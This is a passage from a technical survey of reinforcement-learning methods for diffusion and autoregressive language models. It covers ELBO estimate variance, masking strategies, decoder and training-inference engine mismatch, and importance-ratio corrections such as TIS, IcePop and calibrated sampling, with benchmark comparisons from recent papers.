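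On the first step after generation, the two models are identical. If both ELBO estimates use the same masks, the log-ratio is exactly zero, however noisy the estimates are, so the clipping bias can't arise. Separate masks would add noise even on this step. With shared masks, the bias can arise on later steps as the models diverge, but software that takes only one step per batch never reaches those steps.

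The gradient is still noisy because it depends on which tokens the software hides. But if the advantage is fixed and the ratio is exactly 1, that noise enters the update linearly and averages out.

Zhu and colleagues compared shared and separate masks in preference training. With four maskings per answer, the score variance was 2.2 with shared masks and 2,184 with separate masks. Separate masks did surprisingly little damage to the finished model. GSM8K accuracy was 82.0 per cent with separate masks and 82.8 with shared masks. Separate masks gave a lower score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark (47.0 against 51.2), but a higher one on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult user requests (15.6 against 13.9). Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate masks may expose the model to more varied data.

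Another possible explanation is that the sigmoid keeps the weight on each pair between 0 and 1. A variance of 2,184 means a standard deviation of about 47, so each weight is close to 0 or 1 almost at random. This amounts to training on a random half of the pairs at full weight, which is wasteful but keeps the update in roughly the right direction. The variance of the gradient rose only from 2.5 to 10.6. An update that exponentiated the same noise would not have this limit on its weights.

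ESPO shares masks, so it should have less clipping noise than in the worked case, and dividing by length reduces the noise further.

### Choosing the masks more carefully

Shared masks reduce the noise in comparisons between models, and complementary masks do the same for each estimate. For "good morning", pairing the mask that hides "good" with the one that hides "morning" always gives −0.92, so the choice of which word to hide no longer affects the estimate. In a longer text, the pair also combines a high masking rate with a low one, which can cancel some of the noise from the masking level. Each pair requires a second network pass.

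GDPO replaces the random masking rate with two or three fixed rates. It scores each answer at these rates and combines the results with fixed weights, using Gaussian quadrature, a standard way to estimate the area under a smooth curve. For "good morning" with independent masking, the average estimate changes linearly with the masking rate, so a single fixed rate of one half gives the right average. For longer texts, Rojas and colleagues repeated each estimate 16 times and compared the results with a reference computed from 1,024 random maskings. Fixed rates gave lower error and variance, and two or three rates achieved most of the gain.

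Using the same masking rates every time introduces a small error that repetition can't average out. It also narrows the range of contexts the network is trained on. The standard three-point rule masks about 11, 50 and 89 per cent of tokens. Even at the highest rate, about 29 tokens of a 256-token answer remain visible, so training rarely scores the decoder's first choices in the nearly blank context where it made them.

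On Countdown, Rojas and colleagues trained four models with the same settings and changed only the ELBO estimator. More accurate estimators produced models with higher test accuracy on this task, and three fixed rates beat random ones even when the random method used more passes. GDPO was still sensitive to its learning rate. It usually needed a lower one than d1's method and could diverge otherwise, perhaps because it exponentiates the ELBO difference for the whole answer without first dividing by length.

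### Drawing more masks

Averaging over $n$ independent maskings divides the variance by $n$. In the LLaDA 1.5 experiments, spreading a fixed number of maskings over more levels also lowered the variance, as expected when level noise dominates. With four maskings, the score variance was 7.3 with one level, 4.7 with two and 2.2 with four.

Going from one masking to eight reduced the variance from 44.0 to 1.0 and raised GSM8K accuracy from 80.1 to 83.3 per cent. The variance fell by far more than the eightfold drop the formula predicts, possibly because each setting produced a different trained model, so these figures are only a rough check on the theory. Eight maskings took about eight times as much training computation as one, although Zhu and colleagues put the total below 0.5 per cent of the computation used for pretraining.

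Memory is a tighter constraint in online reinforcement learning. To differentiate the exponential of an average, the software has to keep the intermediate results of every network pass until it has computed the whole average. *Boundary-Guided Policy Optimization for Memory-efficient RL of Diffusion Large Language Models* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that only two to four maskings per answer could fit in memory with the usual objective. Its method, BGPO, replaces the exponential with a sum in which each term depends on one masking, so the software can process the terms one after another. The experiments used 16 maskings for most tasks and 32 for Sudoku.

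With $d_j$ for the change in the estimate from masking $j$ since the batch was generated, the terms are

$$g_j=\frac{A}{n}(1+d_j)\ \text{ if } A\ge0,\qquad g_j=\frac{A}{n}\,e^{d_j}\ \text{ if } A<0.$$

On the first step, every $d_j$ is zero, and the gradient equals that of the original ELBO objective. On later steps, a reward's gradient keeps a multiplier of 1, while a penalty's is multiplied by $e^{d_j}$, so noise in $d_j$ changes only the penalty's multiplier. If $d_j$ is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance, penalties become about 13 per cent stronger on average. Drawing more maskings doesn't remove this bias, because the software exponentiates each masking's $d_j$ before averaging.

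When Lin and colleagues took two steps per batch, the mixed formula still worked best. It reached 44.9 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 42.1 for the linear formula alone and 43.1 for the exponential alone. With one step per batch, BGPO reached 45.7.

They also measured the gradients directly, by recomputing the gradient of one batch eight times and comparing it with a reference from 256 maskings. Both the spread and the bias fell as the number of maskings rose. The gradient from d1's method had a large spread and a large bias. Accuracy improved more slowly:

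| Maskings per answer | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 83.5 |
| 2 | 44.1 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 44.1 | 83.0 |
| 8 | 45.3 | 83.9 |
| 16 | 45.7 | 84.3 |

Training with even one masking per answer improved considerably on the untrained model's 39.6 and 79.3 per cent. The extra maskings lengthened each training step only slightly, because generation again took most of the time.

### Scoring fewer tokens

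*Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Spatio-Temporal Pruning (STP), which shortens the part of the answer that needs an estimate. STP copies 5 per cent of the tokens from an earlier answer, usually one the model wrote itself, and leaves them out of the ELBO. It also skips the last 5 per cent of the generation steps by filling in all the remaining tokens at once.

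On MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes, the full method raised accuracy from 34.2 to 36.2 per cent and cut training time by about a fifth. On Countdown, accuracy rose from 36.3 to 66.0 per cent. The variance of the ELBO estimates was lower throughout the MATH run, but this probably doesn't explain all of the gain. Skipping the final steps alone gave the best MATH result, 36.6 per cent, compared with 35.2 for copying tokens alone, yet in the paper's proof none of the variance reduction comes from skipping steps.

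Copied tokens also change what the model explores. When Liu and colleagues raised the share of copied tokens to 10 per cent, accuracy on MATH fell back to 34.2, the same as without copying. They never copied tokens from inside the final-answer tags, because the model could then be rewarded for an answer it hadn't generated.

### Which outputs have noisier estimates

Longer answers should have noisier ELBO estimates. If an answer doubles in length and its tokens remain about equally predictable, the difference between its scores when nearly complete and nearly blank doubles, and so does the standard deviation from the masking level. The standard deviation from the choice of which tokens to mask grows by only about 40 per cent if the tokens contribute roughly independently. Dividing by length cancels the growth in noise from the masking level and makes the noise from the choice of tokens smaller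 for long answers. The proof for STP assumes that variance grows in proportion to the number of tokens, which fits the choice of tokens but understates the effect of the masking level.

The network's uncertainty affects the noise less directly. Suppose the network gives every token of a text a probability of 0.1, whatever else is visible. If the software always hides the same number of tokens, every masking gives the same estimate, so there is no noise. If it hides each token independently, the number of hidden tokens varies and so does the estimate. This noise is greater when the tokens are less probable.

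The masking level matters most when predictions depend heavily on context. A variable name may be almost impossible to guess when the whole program is masked, but nearly certain once another line that uses it is visible. The same goes for an intermediate result that a later step repeats. By this reasoning, tightly connected programs and derivations should have noisier estimates than strings of stock phrases of the same length. Where the clipping bias applies, these programs and derivations would need a higher success rate to be reinforced.

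The measurements so far don't settle whether this happens. Rojas and colleagues pooled 1,000 web texts, and Zhu and colleagues report one average variance for each setting. A direct test would be to estimate each sampled answer's ELBO several times, then compare the spread of the estimates with the answer's length, its predictability in different contexts and how often clipping removed its gradient.

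## When one distribution writes the text and another scores it

The policy gradient averages over outputs the model generates. This average is correct only if the log-probabilities in the update come from the same distribution that generated the outputs, and in practice they usually come from a different one. A diffusion model's decoder fills in text in a way that the ELBO doesn't account for. With autoregressive models, developers usually generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Researchers call both problems training-inference mismatch.

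### Decoder mismatch

When Wang and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B with SPG, the decoder split each 256-token answer into eight blocks of 32 tokens and finished each block before starting the next. At each step it filled the two positions in the current block where the network's confidence was highest. The standard ELBO estimate instead hides random tokens anywhere in the answer. If it hides each token with probability one half, the first block stays fully visible about once in four billion draws. The decoder always completes the first block before the answer is half finished, so random masking almost never produces the half-finished texts that occur during decoding.

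In *GDSD*, Tang and colleagues write out the probability of what such a decoder does:

$$\pi_{\text{sample}}(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K} m(F_k\mid y_k,x)\prod_{i\in F_k}p_{\text{old}}(y^i\mid y_k,x).$$

Here $y_k$ is the partial text before step $k$, $F_k$ is the set of positions the decoder fills at that step, and $m$ is the probability that its rule picks those positions. Strictly, the whole expression is the probability of one path. The ELBO has no factor like $m$.

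The importance ratio doesn't correct for this difference, because it compares the current model's ELBO with the old model's ELBO, and neither measures how likely the decoder was to produce the output. On the first gradient step the ratio is 1 for every output, however much the decoder's probabilities differ from the ELBO's estimates.

Much of an update can therefore go towards changing predictions that the decoder never uses. Those predictions share parameters with the ones it does use, so changing them still reinforces the output to some extent. How much depends on how well the network generalises from the partial texts used for scoring to those that arise during decoding.

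### Block-wise masking

Wang and colleagues partly repair the mismatch by masking block by block. The software picks one block at random, masks random tokens inside it and masks every later block completely. It also masks 15 per cent of the tokens in the prompt and the earlier blocks, to make training more stable. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three answer lengths, for two of SPG's penalties.

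| Penalty | Masking | MATH-500 | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUBO | Random | 36.7 | 45.4 |
| EUBO | Block-wise | 36.7 | 69.3 |
| Mixture | Random | 36.9 | 62.8 |
| Mixture | Block-wise | 38.4 | 69.9 |

On Countdown, the change of masking added 23.9 points with the EUBO and 7.1 with the mixture. The EUBO probably does worse with random masking because its gradient favours confident predictions. A network tends to be most confident when it has the text on both sides of a gap, but a block decoder never has the later blocks.

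As in LLaDA2.1, the order inside each block stays random in the surrogate, so the repair is only partial.

Scoring text the way one decoder writes it could make the model work well only with that decoder. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the block size, removing the blocks, and filling positions in random order. In every case, SPG's average accuracy over four benchmarks stayed well above that of the other training methods, so what the model learned was not specific to the decoder used in training.

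### Training without a ratio

GDSD removes the importance ratio altogether. Like *wd1*, it aims for the old distribution multiplied by a factor proportional to $\exp(\psi A)$. Tang and colleagues show that, if all the models use the same random masking, this target also fixes the ideal predictions for a partly masked text $y_t$:

$$p^*(y\mid y_t,x)\ \propto\ p_{\text{old}}(y\mid y_t,x)\,\exp(\psi A).$$

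Leaving out a term for the reference model, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(d_\theta-\psi A)^2\big],\qquad d_\theta=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid y_t,x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid y_t,x)}.$$

This loss doesn't include the unknown constant of proportionality. Tang and colleagues tried ignoring the constant, and also tried centring, which removes it by subtracting the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary at each position.

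Differentiating the square gives each answer an effective weight proportional to $\psi A-d_\theta$. A penalty therefore weakens as the answer's log-probability falls, much like the self-correcting weight in *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models*.

Tang and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that GDSD bypasses the mismatch entirely because distillation can learn from text of any origin. On the first step, $d_\theta$ is zero, and without centring the update is an advantage-weighted sum of log-probabilities under random masks, much like an ELBO update. Training still uses partial texts that the decoder never creates.

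The origin of the text matters because the network predicts hidden tokens separately and so cannot match its target in every context. With both the noun and the verb hidden in the earlier sentences, the target raises "cat sleeps" and "cats sleep" by 0.2 each and lowers "cat sleep" and "cats sleeps" by 0.8 each. Both pairs contain the same four words, so a network that adjusts each word separately has to change both pairs by the same total. The result is a compromise that depends on which texts and masks the network trains on.

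The results are strong on some tasks. These are average accuracies in per cent over three answer lengths, with ESPO, the ELBO-based method of Ou and colleagues, for comparison:

| Training | Dream-7B, Sudoku | Dream-7B, Countdown | LLaDA-8B, Sudoku | LLaDA-8B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPO | 71.8 | 66.8 | 86.0 | 81.0 |
| GDSD | 81.3 | 67.5 | 89.4 | 83.1 |
| GDSD with centring | 91.4 | 83.5 | 91.0 | 80.4 |

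On Dream-7B, GDSD with centring gained 19.6 points on Sudoku and 16.7 on Countdown. Nearly all of the Countdown gain and about half of the Sudoku gain came from centring, which deals with the missing constant and is unrelated to the decoder. On LLaDA-8B, centring lowered the Countdown score. LLaDA also gained less overall, although its block-by-block decoding should make the mismatch with random masking worse. Its higher starting scores left less room for improvement, but these results don't suggest that GDSD helped mainly by fixing decoder mismatch.

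### One token, two probabilities

An autoregressive model has an exact log-probability, but different software can compute slightly different values for it. Developers generate text with an inference engine such as vLLM, which is built for speed, and compute gradients with a separate training engine. Both load the same parameters, but computers round after each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. Even a single engine may change the order of its additions when the batch size changes.

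*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the probabilities from the inference and training engines for a sentence generated by Qwen3-8B, "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two engines assigned nearly the same probability to most tokens. After "states", however, the inference engine generated "that", while the training engine's most likely continuation was a colon and a line break, with a probability of about 0.56. In a training run with a smaller model, the average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest in a batch could approach 1, which corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in probability.

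The researchers built an inference engine, VeXact, to test whether such differences matter. It uses the same model code as the training engine and always adds numbers in the same order, so its log-probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. Comparing training runs that use VeXact with runs that use vLLM isolates the effect of the mismatch, because everything else stays the same.

### Matched and unmatched runs

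The first comparison used REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient with one update per batch and no clipping. The larger model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. With vLLM, its reward rose at first but declined after step 280. Training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training stayed stable, and the training reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score 0.534. A 1.7-billion-parameter model without experts showed the same contrast.

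GRPO also needs the old model's probability for its importance ratio. The software can obtain it by recomputation, in which the training engine scores the finished text again, or by bypass, which reuses the probabilities that the inference engine recorded while writing:

$$\rho_{\text{recompute}}=\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}},\qquad \rho_{\text{bypass}}=\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{infer}}}.$$

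The researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with both. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at about 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, then partly recovered. It dropped again after step 1,610 and was close to zero after step 1,665. With bypass, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. VeXact also did better in runs with other random seeds, another dataset and a Llama model.

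These runs are the best evidence that rounding differences alone can ruin training. All of them used mathematics problems, though, and the detailed GRPO comparisons used small models.

### What the monitors missed

Developers often watch for problems by using the importance ratio to estimate the KL divergence between the current and old models. Two common estimates for a token are $-\log\rho$ and $\rho-1-\log\rho$. In the recomputation run, both stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling. This makes sense because recomputation takes both probabilities from the training engine, so the ratio leaves out the distribution the text was sampled from. With bypass, both estimates rose noticeably.

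A different measurement did pick up the problem. For tokens that clipping had not removed, the researchers calculated

$$C=-(\rho-1)A,$$

the part of the loss that comes from the ratio differing from 1. They did this twice for each token, once with each denominator. With VeXact the two values were identical. With vLLM, the values based on the inference engine's probabilities stayed near zero, while those based on recomputed probabilities separated by the sign of the advantage. The shift was positive and larger for penalised tokens.

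For a penalised token, a positive $C$ means a ratio above 1. If the advantage is −1 and the ratio is 1.1, $C$ is 0.1 and the effective weight is −1.1 instead of −1. Recomputation therefore made penalties too strong, as noise and clipping can also do. This skew appeared while the KL estimates still looked normal, but the measurement doesn't prove that it caused the collapse.

Bypass uses the right denominator but still fails. VeXact's developers argue that this is because the gradient comes from the training engine. It therefore improves the training engine's version of the model, and some of that improvement disappears when the inference engine loads the new parameters.

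They tested this by rescoring earlier outputs after each update during the first ten steps of training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. With the ordinary engine, 17.3 per cent of token log-probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none with VeXact. In these cases, a rewarded token became less probable or a penalised one more probable.

The zero is surprising because Deng and colleagues saw correct answers lose probability even with exact log-probabilities. Their experiments measured whole answers to selected questions, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, an audit using this sign test would need a matched run as a baseline, because things other than mismatch can also cause a wrong sign.

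### How mismatch reinforces irrelevant choices

Marek and Ryabinin identify a part of the error that has nothing to do with which tokens earned the reward. Let $q$ be the inference engine's distribution for the next token and $s$ the gradient of the token's log-probability in the training engine. The average update then splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s]+\operatorname{Cov}_q(R,s).$$

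The covariance term links particular tokens to their rewards. The other term, called drift, depends on the rewards only through their average. When the engines agree, $\mathbb{E}_q[s]$ is zero, so the drift vanishes.

Suppose the next word can be "so" or "thus" and the choice has no effect on the reward. The training engine gives each word probability 0.50, and the inference engine gives "so" 0.52. If one adjustable score controls the choice, the gradient is +0.5 for "so" and −0.5 for "thus". With a reward of 1 for every output, the average push towards "so" is

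$$0.52\times0.5-0.48\times0.5=0.02.$$

After the update, the inference engine loads the new parameters and adds its bias again, so the push recurs with every update. Training gradually makes "so" more common even though the word brings no extra reward.

Subtracting the group mean removes the drift in this case, because equal rewards give zero advantages, but it doesn't remove drift in general. Partway through a promising solution, the expected advantage might be +0.3, which gives a push of 0.006 towards "so". After a mistake, it might be −0.3, and the push reverses. The model then learns to write "so" when a solution is going well and "thus" when it is going badly.

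Marek and Ryabinin's score centring subtracts $\mathbb{E}_q[s]$ from every token's gradient. The software estimates this expectation from the inference engine's 128 most likely tokens at each position. They tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, rounding the inference engine's numbers to fewer and fewer bits. With mild rounding, even uncorrected training stayed stable for 800 steps and did as well as the corrected runs. As the rounding became coarser, score centring began to outperform methods based on importance ratios. They had trouble finding naturally occurring mismatches severe enough to distinguish the best methods in short runs, so the collapses with vLLM may not be typical of other systems.

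### Why fixed caps fall on unlikely tokens

The older remedy multiplies each token's gradient by $k=p/q$, where $p$ is the training engine's probability for the token and $q$ is now the inference engine's. This corrects exactly for the choice of that token, but a few tokens have very large ratios that make the gradient very noisy, so developers limit the ratio.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain which tokens such limits affect. They measure the disagreement between engines as a difference in log-odds:

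$$e=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Exponentiating gives $\exp(e)=\dfrac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$. Multiplying by $1-p$ leaves $p(1-q)/q$, which is $p/q-p$. Therefore

$$k=p+(1-p)\exp(e).$$

When $e=\log 2$, the odds differ by a factor of 2. Then $k$ is 0.2 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 for a token with $p=0.2$, and 0.99 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01 for a token with $p=0.99$. The same disagreement between the engines almost doubles the weight of the unlikely token but barely changes the weight of the likely one.

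A cap of 2 on $k$ takes effect at $p=0.2$ once the odds differ by a factor of 2.25, but at $p=0.99$ only once they differ by a factor of 101. On a mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that the spread of $e$ hardly depended on the model's confidence, changing by less than a factor of two while $1-p$ varied over six orders of magnitude. Fixed caps therefore act mainly on unlikely tokens, even though the engines disagree about them no more than about others.

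A large $k$ means that the inference engine sampled a token too rarely, and the extra weight corrects for this. Capping $k$ therefore leaves both rewards and penalties on that token too weak. This affects what training reinforces, because a new behaviour usually starts with a token to which the model assigns low probability.

Yu and colleagues propose calibrated importance sampling, which limits $\exp(e)$ instead. In terms of $k$, the cap becomes $1+\lambda(1-p)$. With their $\lambda=2.3$, the cap is 2.84 at $p=0.2$ and 1.02 at $p=0.99$. They loosen it slightly for nearly certain tokens, because rounding in the stored log-probabilities would otherwise trigger it.

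### Comparing the corrections

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) weights each token by $k$, up to a fixed cap. IcePop also weights tokens by $k$, but removes a token's gradient when $k$ falls outside a fixed interval. If the training engine gives a token probability 0.40 and the inference engine gives it 0.05, the ratio $k$ is 8. TIS with a cap of 2 would use a weight of 2, calibrated importance sampling would use 2.38, and IcePop with an upper limit below 8 would remove the token's gradient.

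Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K with each method. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and three random seeds. FP16 is a 16-bit number format with finer rounding than the usual BF16.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact ratio | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
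| TIS | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| IcePop | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| FP16 | 31.02 | 36.07 | 68.53 |
| Calibrated | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

Calibrated importance sampling had the highest average on all three models, but the margins were small. On Qwen1.5-MoE it beat IcePop by 0.6 points, about as much as IcePop's score varied between seeds. IcePop's fixed interval also mainly affects unlikely tokens, so its close result suggests that the position of the cap is not all that matters.

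A more direct test supports the argument about position. Yu and colleagues lowered the TIS cap to 1.13, so that it truncated 4.3 per cent of tokens, close to the calibrated method's 3.8 per cent. Average accuracy on Qwen1.5-MoE fell to 8.88, compared with 34.78 for the calibrated method. Accuracy was similarly low, at 6.01, when they raised the weights of tokens with small ratios. The inference engine wrote these tokens too often, and the small ratio keeps them from receiving too much weight.

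Higher precision addresses the cause of the mismatch and leaves the weights alone, but FP16 had little effect in these runs. FP16 reduces rounding errors but doesn't eliminate them. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can still send a token to different experts in the two engines, and Yu and colleagues found that such disagreements greatly amplify the largest errors.

Expert-routing replay addresses that problem directly. The inference engine records which experts it used for each token, and the training engine uses the same ones. Replay should help most with the extreme ratios that make exact correction noisy. It requires storing the routing choices, doesn't help models without experts and leaves ordinary rounding differences in place. Yu and colleagues describe replay but didn't include it in their comparison, so how accurate it is relative to the other corrections is still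 an open question.

VeXact's developers compared several corrections with their matched run. The closest to that run was TIS combined with a rule that rejects a whole answer if the engines disagree too much over its full length. One version of the rule adds up a per-token disagreement score that is never negative, so long answers would reach the limit more easily than short ones. This could make training favour shorter answers, and the reward curves would not reveal it.

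In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model using a ratio that divides the training engine's current probability by the one the inference engine recorded. They capped the ratio but set no lower limit, the choice that worked best for Yu and colleagues. When answers became very long, the difference between engines grew until it threatened to destabilise training. They then fine-tuned the original base model on shortened correct answers, which made the difference much smaller, and resumed reinforcement learning from there. Such corrections can therefore work at a very large scale, but Tang, Cao and colleagues changed too many things at once to credit any single one.

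### Is the learning rate to blame?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that mismatch is largely an optimisation problem. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the disagreement between engines surged around step 300, just as validation accuracy collapsed. The gradient had also been growing, which they interpret as increasing noise. Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ suppressed the disagreement, even though the engines and their number formats were unchanged. They suspect that large, noisy updates move the model into regions where small rounding errors have larger effects.

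Other remedies were less reliable in these experiments. FP16 training collapsed much as BF16 training did. Most corrections based on importance ratios only delayed the collapse, though TIS applied to each token prevented it.

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy is to start at the full learning rate and later halve it at regular intervals, down to a tenth of its initial value. They time the halvings by when answers suddenly become longer. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the average length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 near step 110. Halving every 204 steps kept training stable, while halving every 250 only postponed the collapse. They also prove that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length raises that limit ninefold.

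The VeXact runs rule out the strongest version of this account, in which the learning rate alone causes the collapse, because the matched and unmatched runs used the same learning rate and only the unmatched ones collapsed. But the two accounts are compatible. If each update contains a small systematic error, a lower learning rate makes each error smaller and gives it less chance to build up. A tenfold reduction also slows useful learning, so some of the benefit may come from delaying the collapse, though Zhang and colleagues note that the slower run did not simply follow the same course as the faster one at a lower speed.

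Part of the disagreement may come from using one name for two things. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, split the log-ratio exactly:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{infer}}}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{infer}}}.$$

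The first term on the right is policy lag, which appears when the inference engine keeps using old parameters while training updates the model. The second is the numerical difference between the engines. This difference stayed near 0.02 per token throughout 40 training steps with an inference engine that stored numbers in 8 bits. When the engine instead kept its initial parameters, policy lag grew a hundredfold, and the distance the model moved depended on the learning rate times the number of steps.

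The two kinds of mismatch also needed different corrections. On Countdown, a 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 46.5 per cent accuracy without mismatch and 26.4 per cent with the 8-bit engine and no correction. Score centring brought accuracy back to 46.5 per cent. With outdated parameters, the model reached only 12.2 per cent using score centring alone, and 32.0 per cent using score centring with importance sampling.

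The constant numerical difference that Li and colleagues found seems to contradict the surge that Zhang and colleagues saw. Policy lag can't explain the surge, because Zhang and colleagues' inference engine received new parameters after every update. But Li and colleagues stopped after 40 steps, long before Zhang and colleagues' run collapsed. The numerical difference may well be steady at first and grow later.

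Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) also provide indirect support for the optimisation account in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*. With two updates per batch, GRPO training stayed about as stable when they removed the ratio as a multiplier but kept clipping. It became unstable when they kept the multiplier and removed clipping. With one update per batch, where clipping never acts, GRPO eventually collapsed. They conclude that training needs a limit on how far the model moves.

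Those experiments concern the old and current models, not two engines. Engine mismatch could even have caused the collapse with one update per batch, since VeXact's single-update runs stayed stable without clipping. Telling the explanations apart would require training models with matched and unmatched engines at several learning rates, for long enough to reach the usual point of collapse. If mismatch causes the error and the learning rate controls how fast it builds up, matched runs should stay stable at learning rates that make unmatched runs collapse, and unmatched runs at lower learning rates should still show more changes against the sign of the advantage than matched runs.

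## Whether training still pursues the intended objective

A biased or noisy update can still produce a good model. Whether it produces the model the developer asked for depends on what the objective was. Usually the objective is the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own outputs. This objective has a known optimum:

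$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ideal model is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, so maximising the objective means minimising the distance to $\pi^*$. From here on, fidelity means closeness to $\pi^*$ by this measure.

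Fidelity differs from the reward a model achieves. Take the earlier model with four answers, two correct and two wrong, and let $\beta=0.5$:

| Model | Probabilities | Mean reward | Distance from optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 0.70, 0.18, 0.07, 0.05 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Both correct answers | 0.80, 0.20, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| First answer only | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Untrained | 0.40, 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

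The two models that never give a wrong answer get more reward than the optimum but are further from it. One of them also no longer gives an equally good alternative answer. Stable training also doesn't show that a run is pursuing the intended objective, since a run that never changed the model would be perfectly stable and would leave it at the bottom of the table.

Experiments usually report rewards and stability because $Z(x)$ is unknown for real models. But it cancels when one compares two outputs to the same prompt:

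$$R_i-R_j=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_j\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)}\right].$$

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this relation into a training loss for image models, with ELBO differences in place of the log-ratios. The relation could also be used to test whether a model is faithful to the intended objective. For a faithful model, plotting reward against the exact log-ratio for many outputs to one prompt gives a straight line with slope $\beta$.

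Without a KL penalty, every model that always earns the maximum reward is equally optimal, and fidelity reduces to the reward achieved.

### When a surrogate changes the objective

Suppose training matches rewards to ELBO differences, as centred reward distillation does. Let $\Delta D(y)$ be the amount by which an output's gap has grown since the reference model. The ELBO difference is the true log-ratio minus $\Delta D$, so a run that matches the rewards perfectly ends at

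$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta+\Delta D(y)\big).$$

This is the optimum for a different reward, $R+\beta\,\Delta D$. If the gap of one long answer grew by 5 while the others stayed the same, that answer would become about 150 times too common relative to them. At $\beta=0.04$, this has the same effect as adding 0.2 to its reward.

The argument holds only if the error varies between outputs for the same prompt and depends on the model's parameters, and if training moves the model to where the error is large enough to matter.

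An error shared by all outputs to a prompt cancels in the same way as $Z(x)$. In an ordinary policy gradient with ratios of 1, it cancels because the advantages in a group sum to zero. The ELBO's error isn't shared in general because, as Turok and colleagues show, the gap comes from the spread of an output's log-probability over filling orders. The gap was 0.22 for "good morning" and zero for "hello there". Answers to a single question may have more similar gaps than texts from different tasks, but nobody has measured how much the gaps vary within a group. The mean-field estimate's error clearly differs between outputs, since the estimate gave "The cat sleeps" and "The cat sleep" the same probability when the true values were 0.40 and 0.10.

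The gap does harm only if it changes during training, and it probably will in a neural network, because the same parameters determine the predictions for every filling order. Jiang and colleagues saw the gap change in their two-token model. If a model's gap is zero, however, a small training step hardly changes it.

The third premise is the weakest. Double drift, the mechanism that Jiang and colleagues propose, would make it true, but they measured the gap only in that small model. A strong KL penalty or a short run may keep a language model close enough to its starting point for the error to stay small. Their theorem also shows that when the gap is small, in the sense that training stops just after self-distillation has brought the ELBO within $\varepsilon$ of its best value, the true gradient of the expected reward is at most of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The model is then close to a point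 where exact training could also stop.

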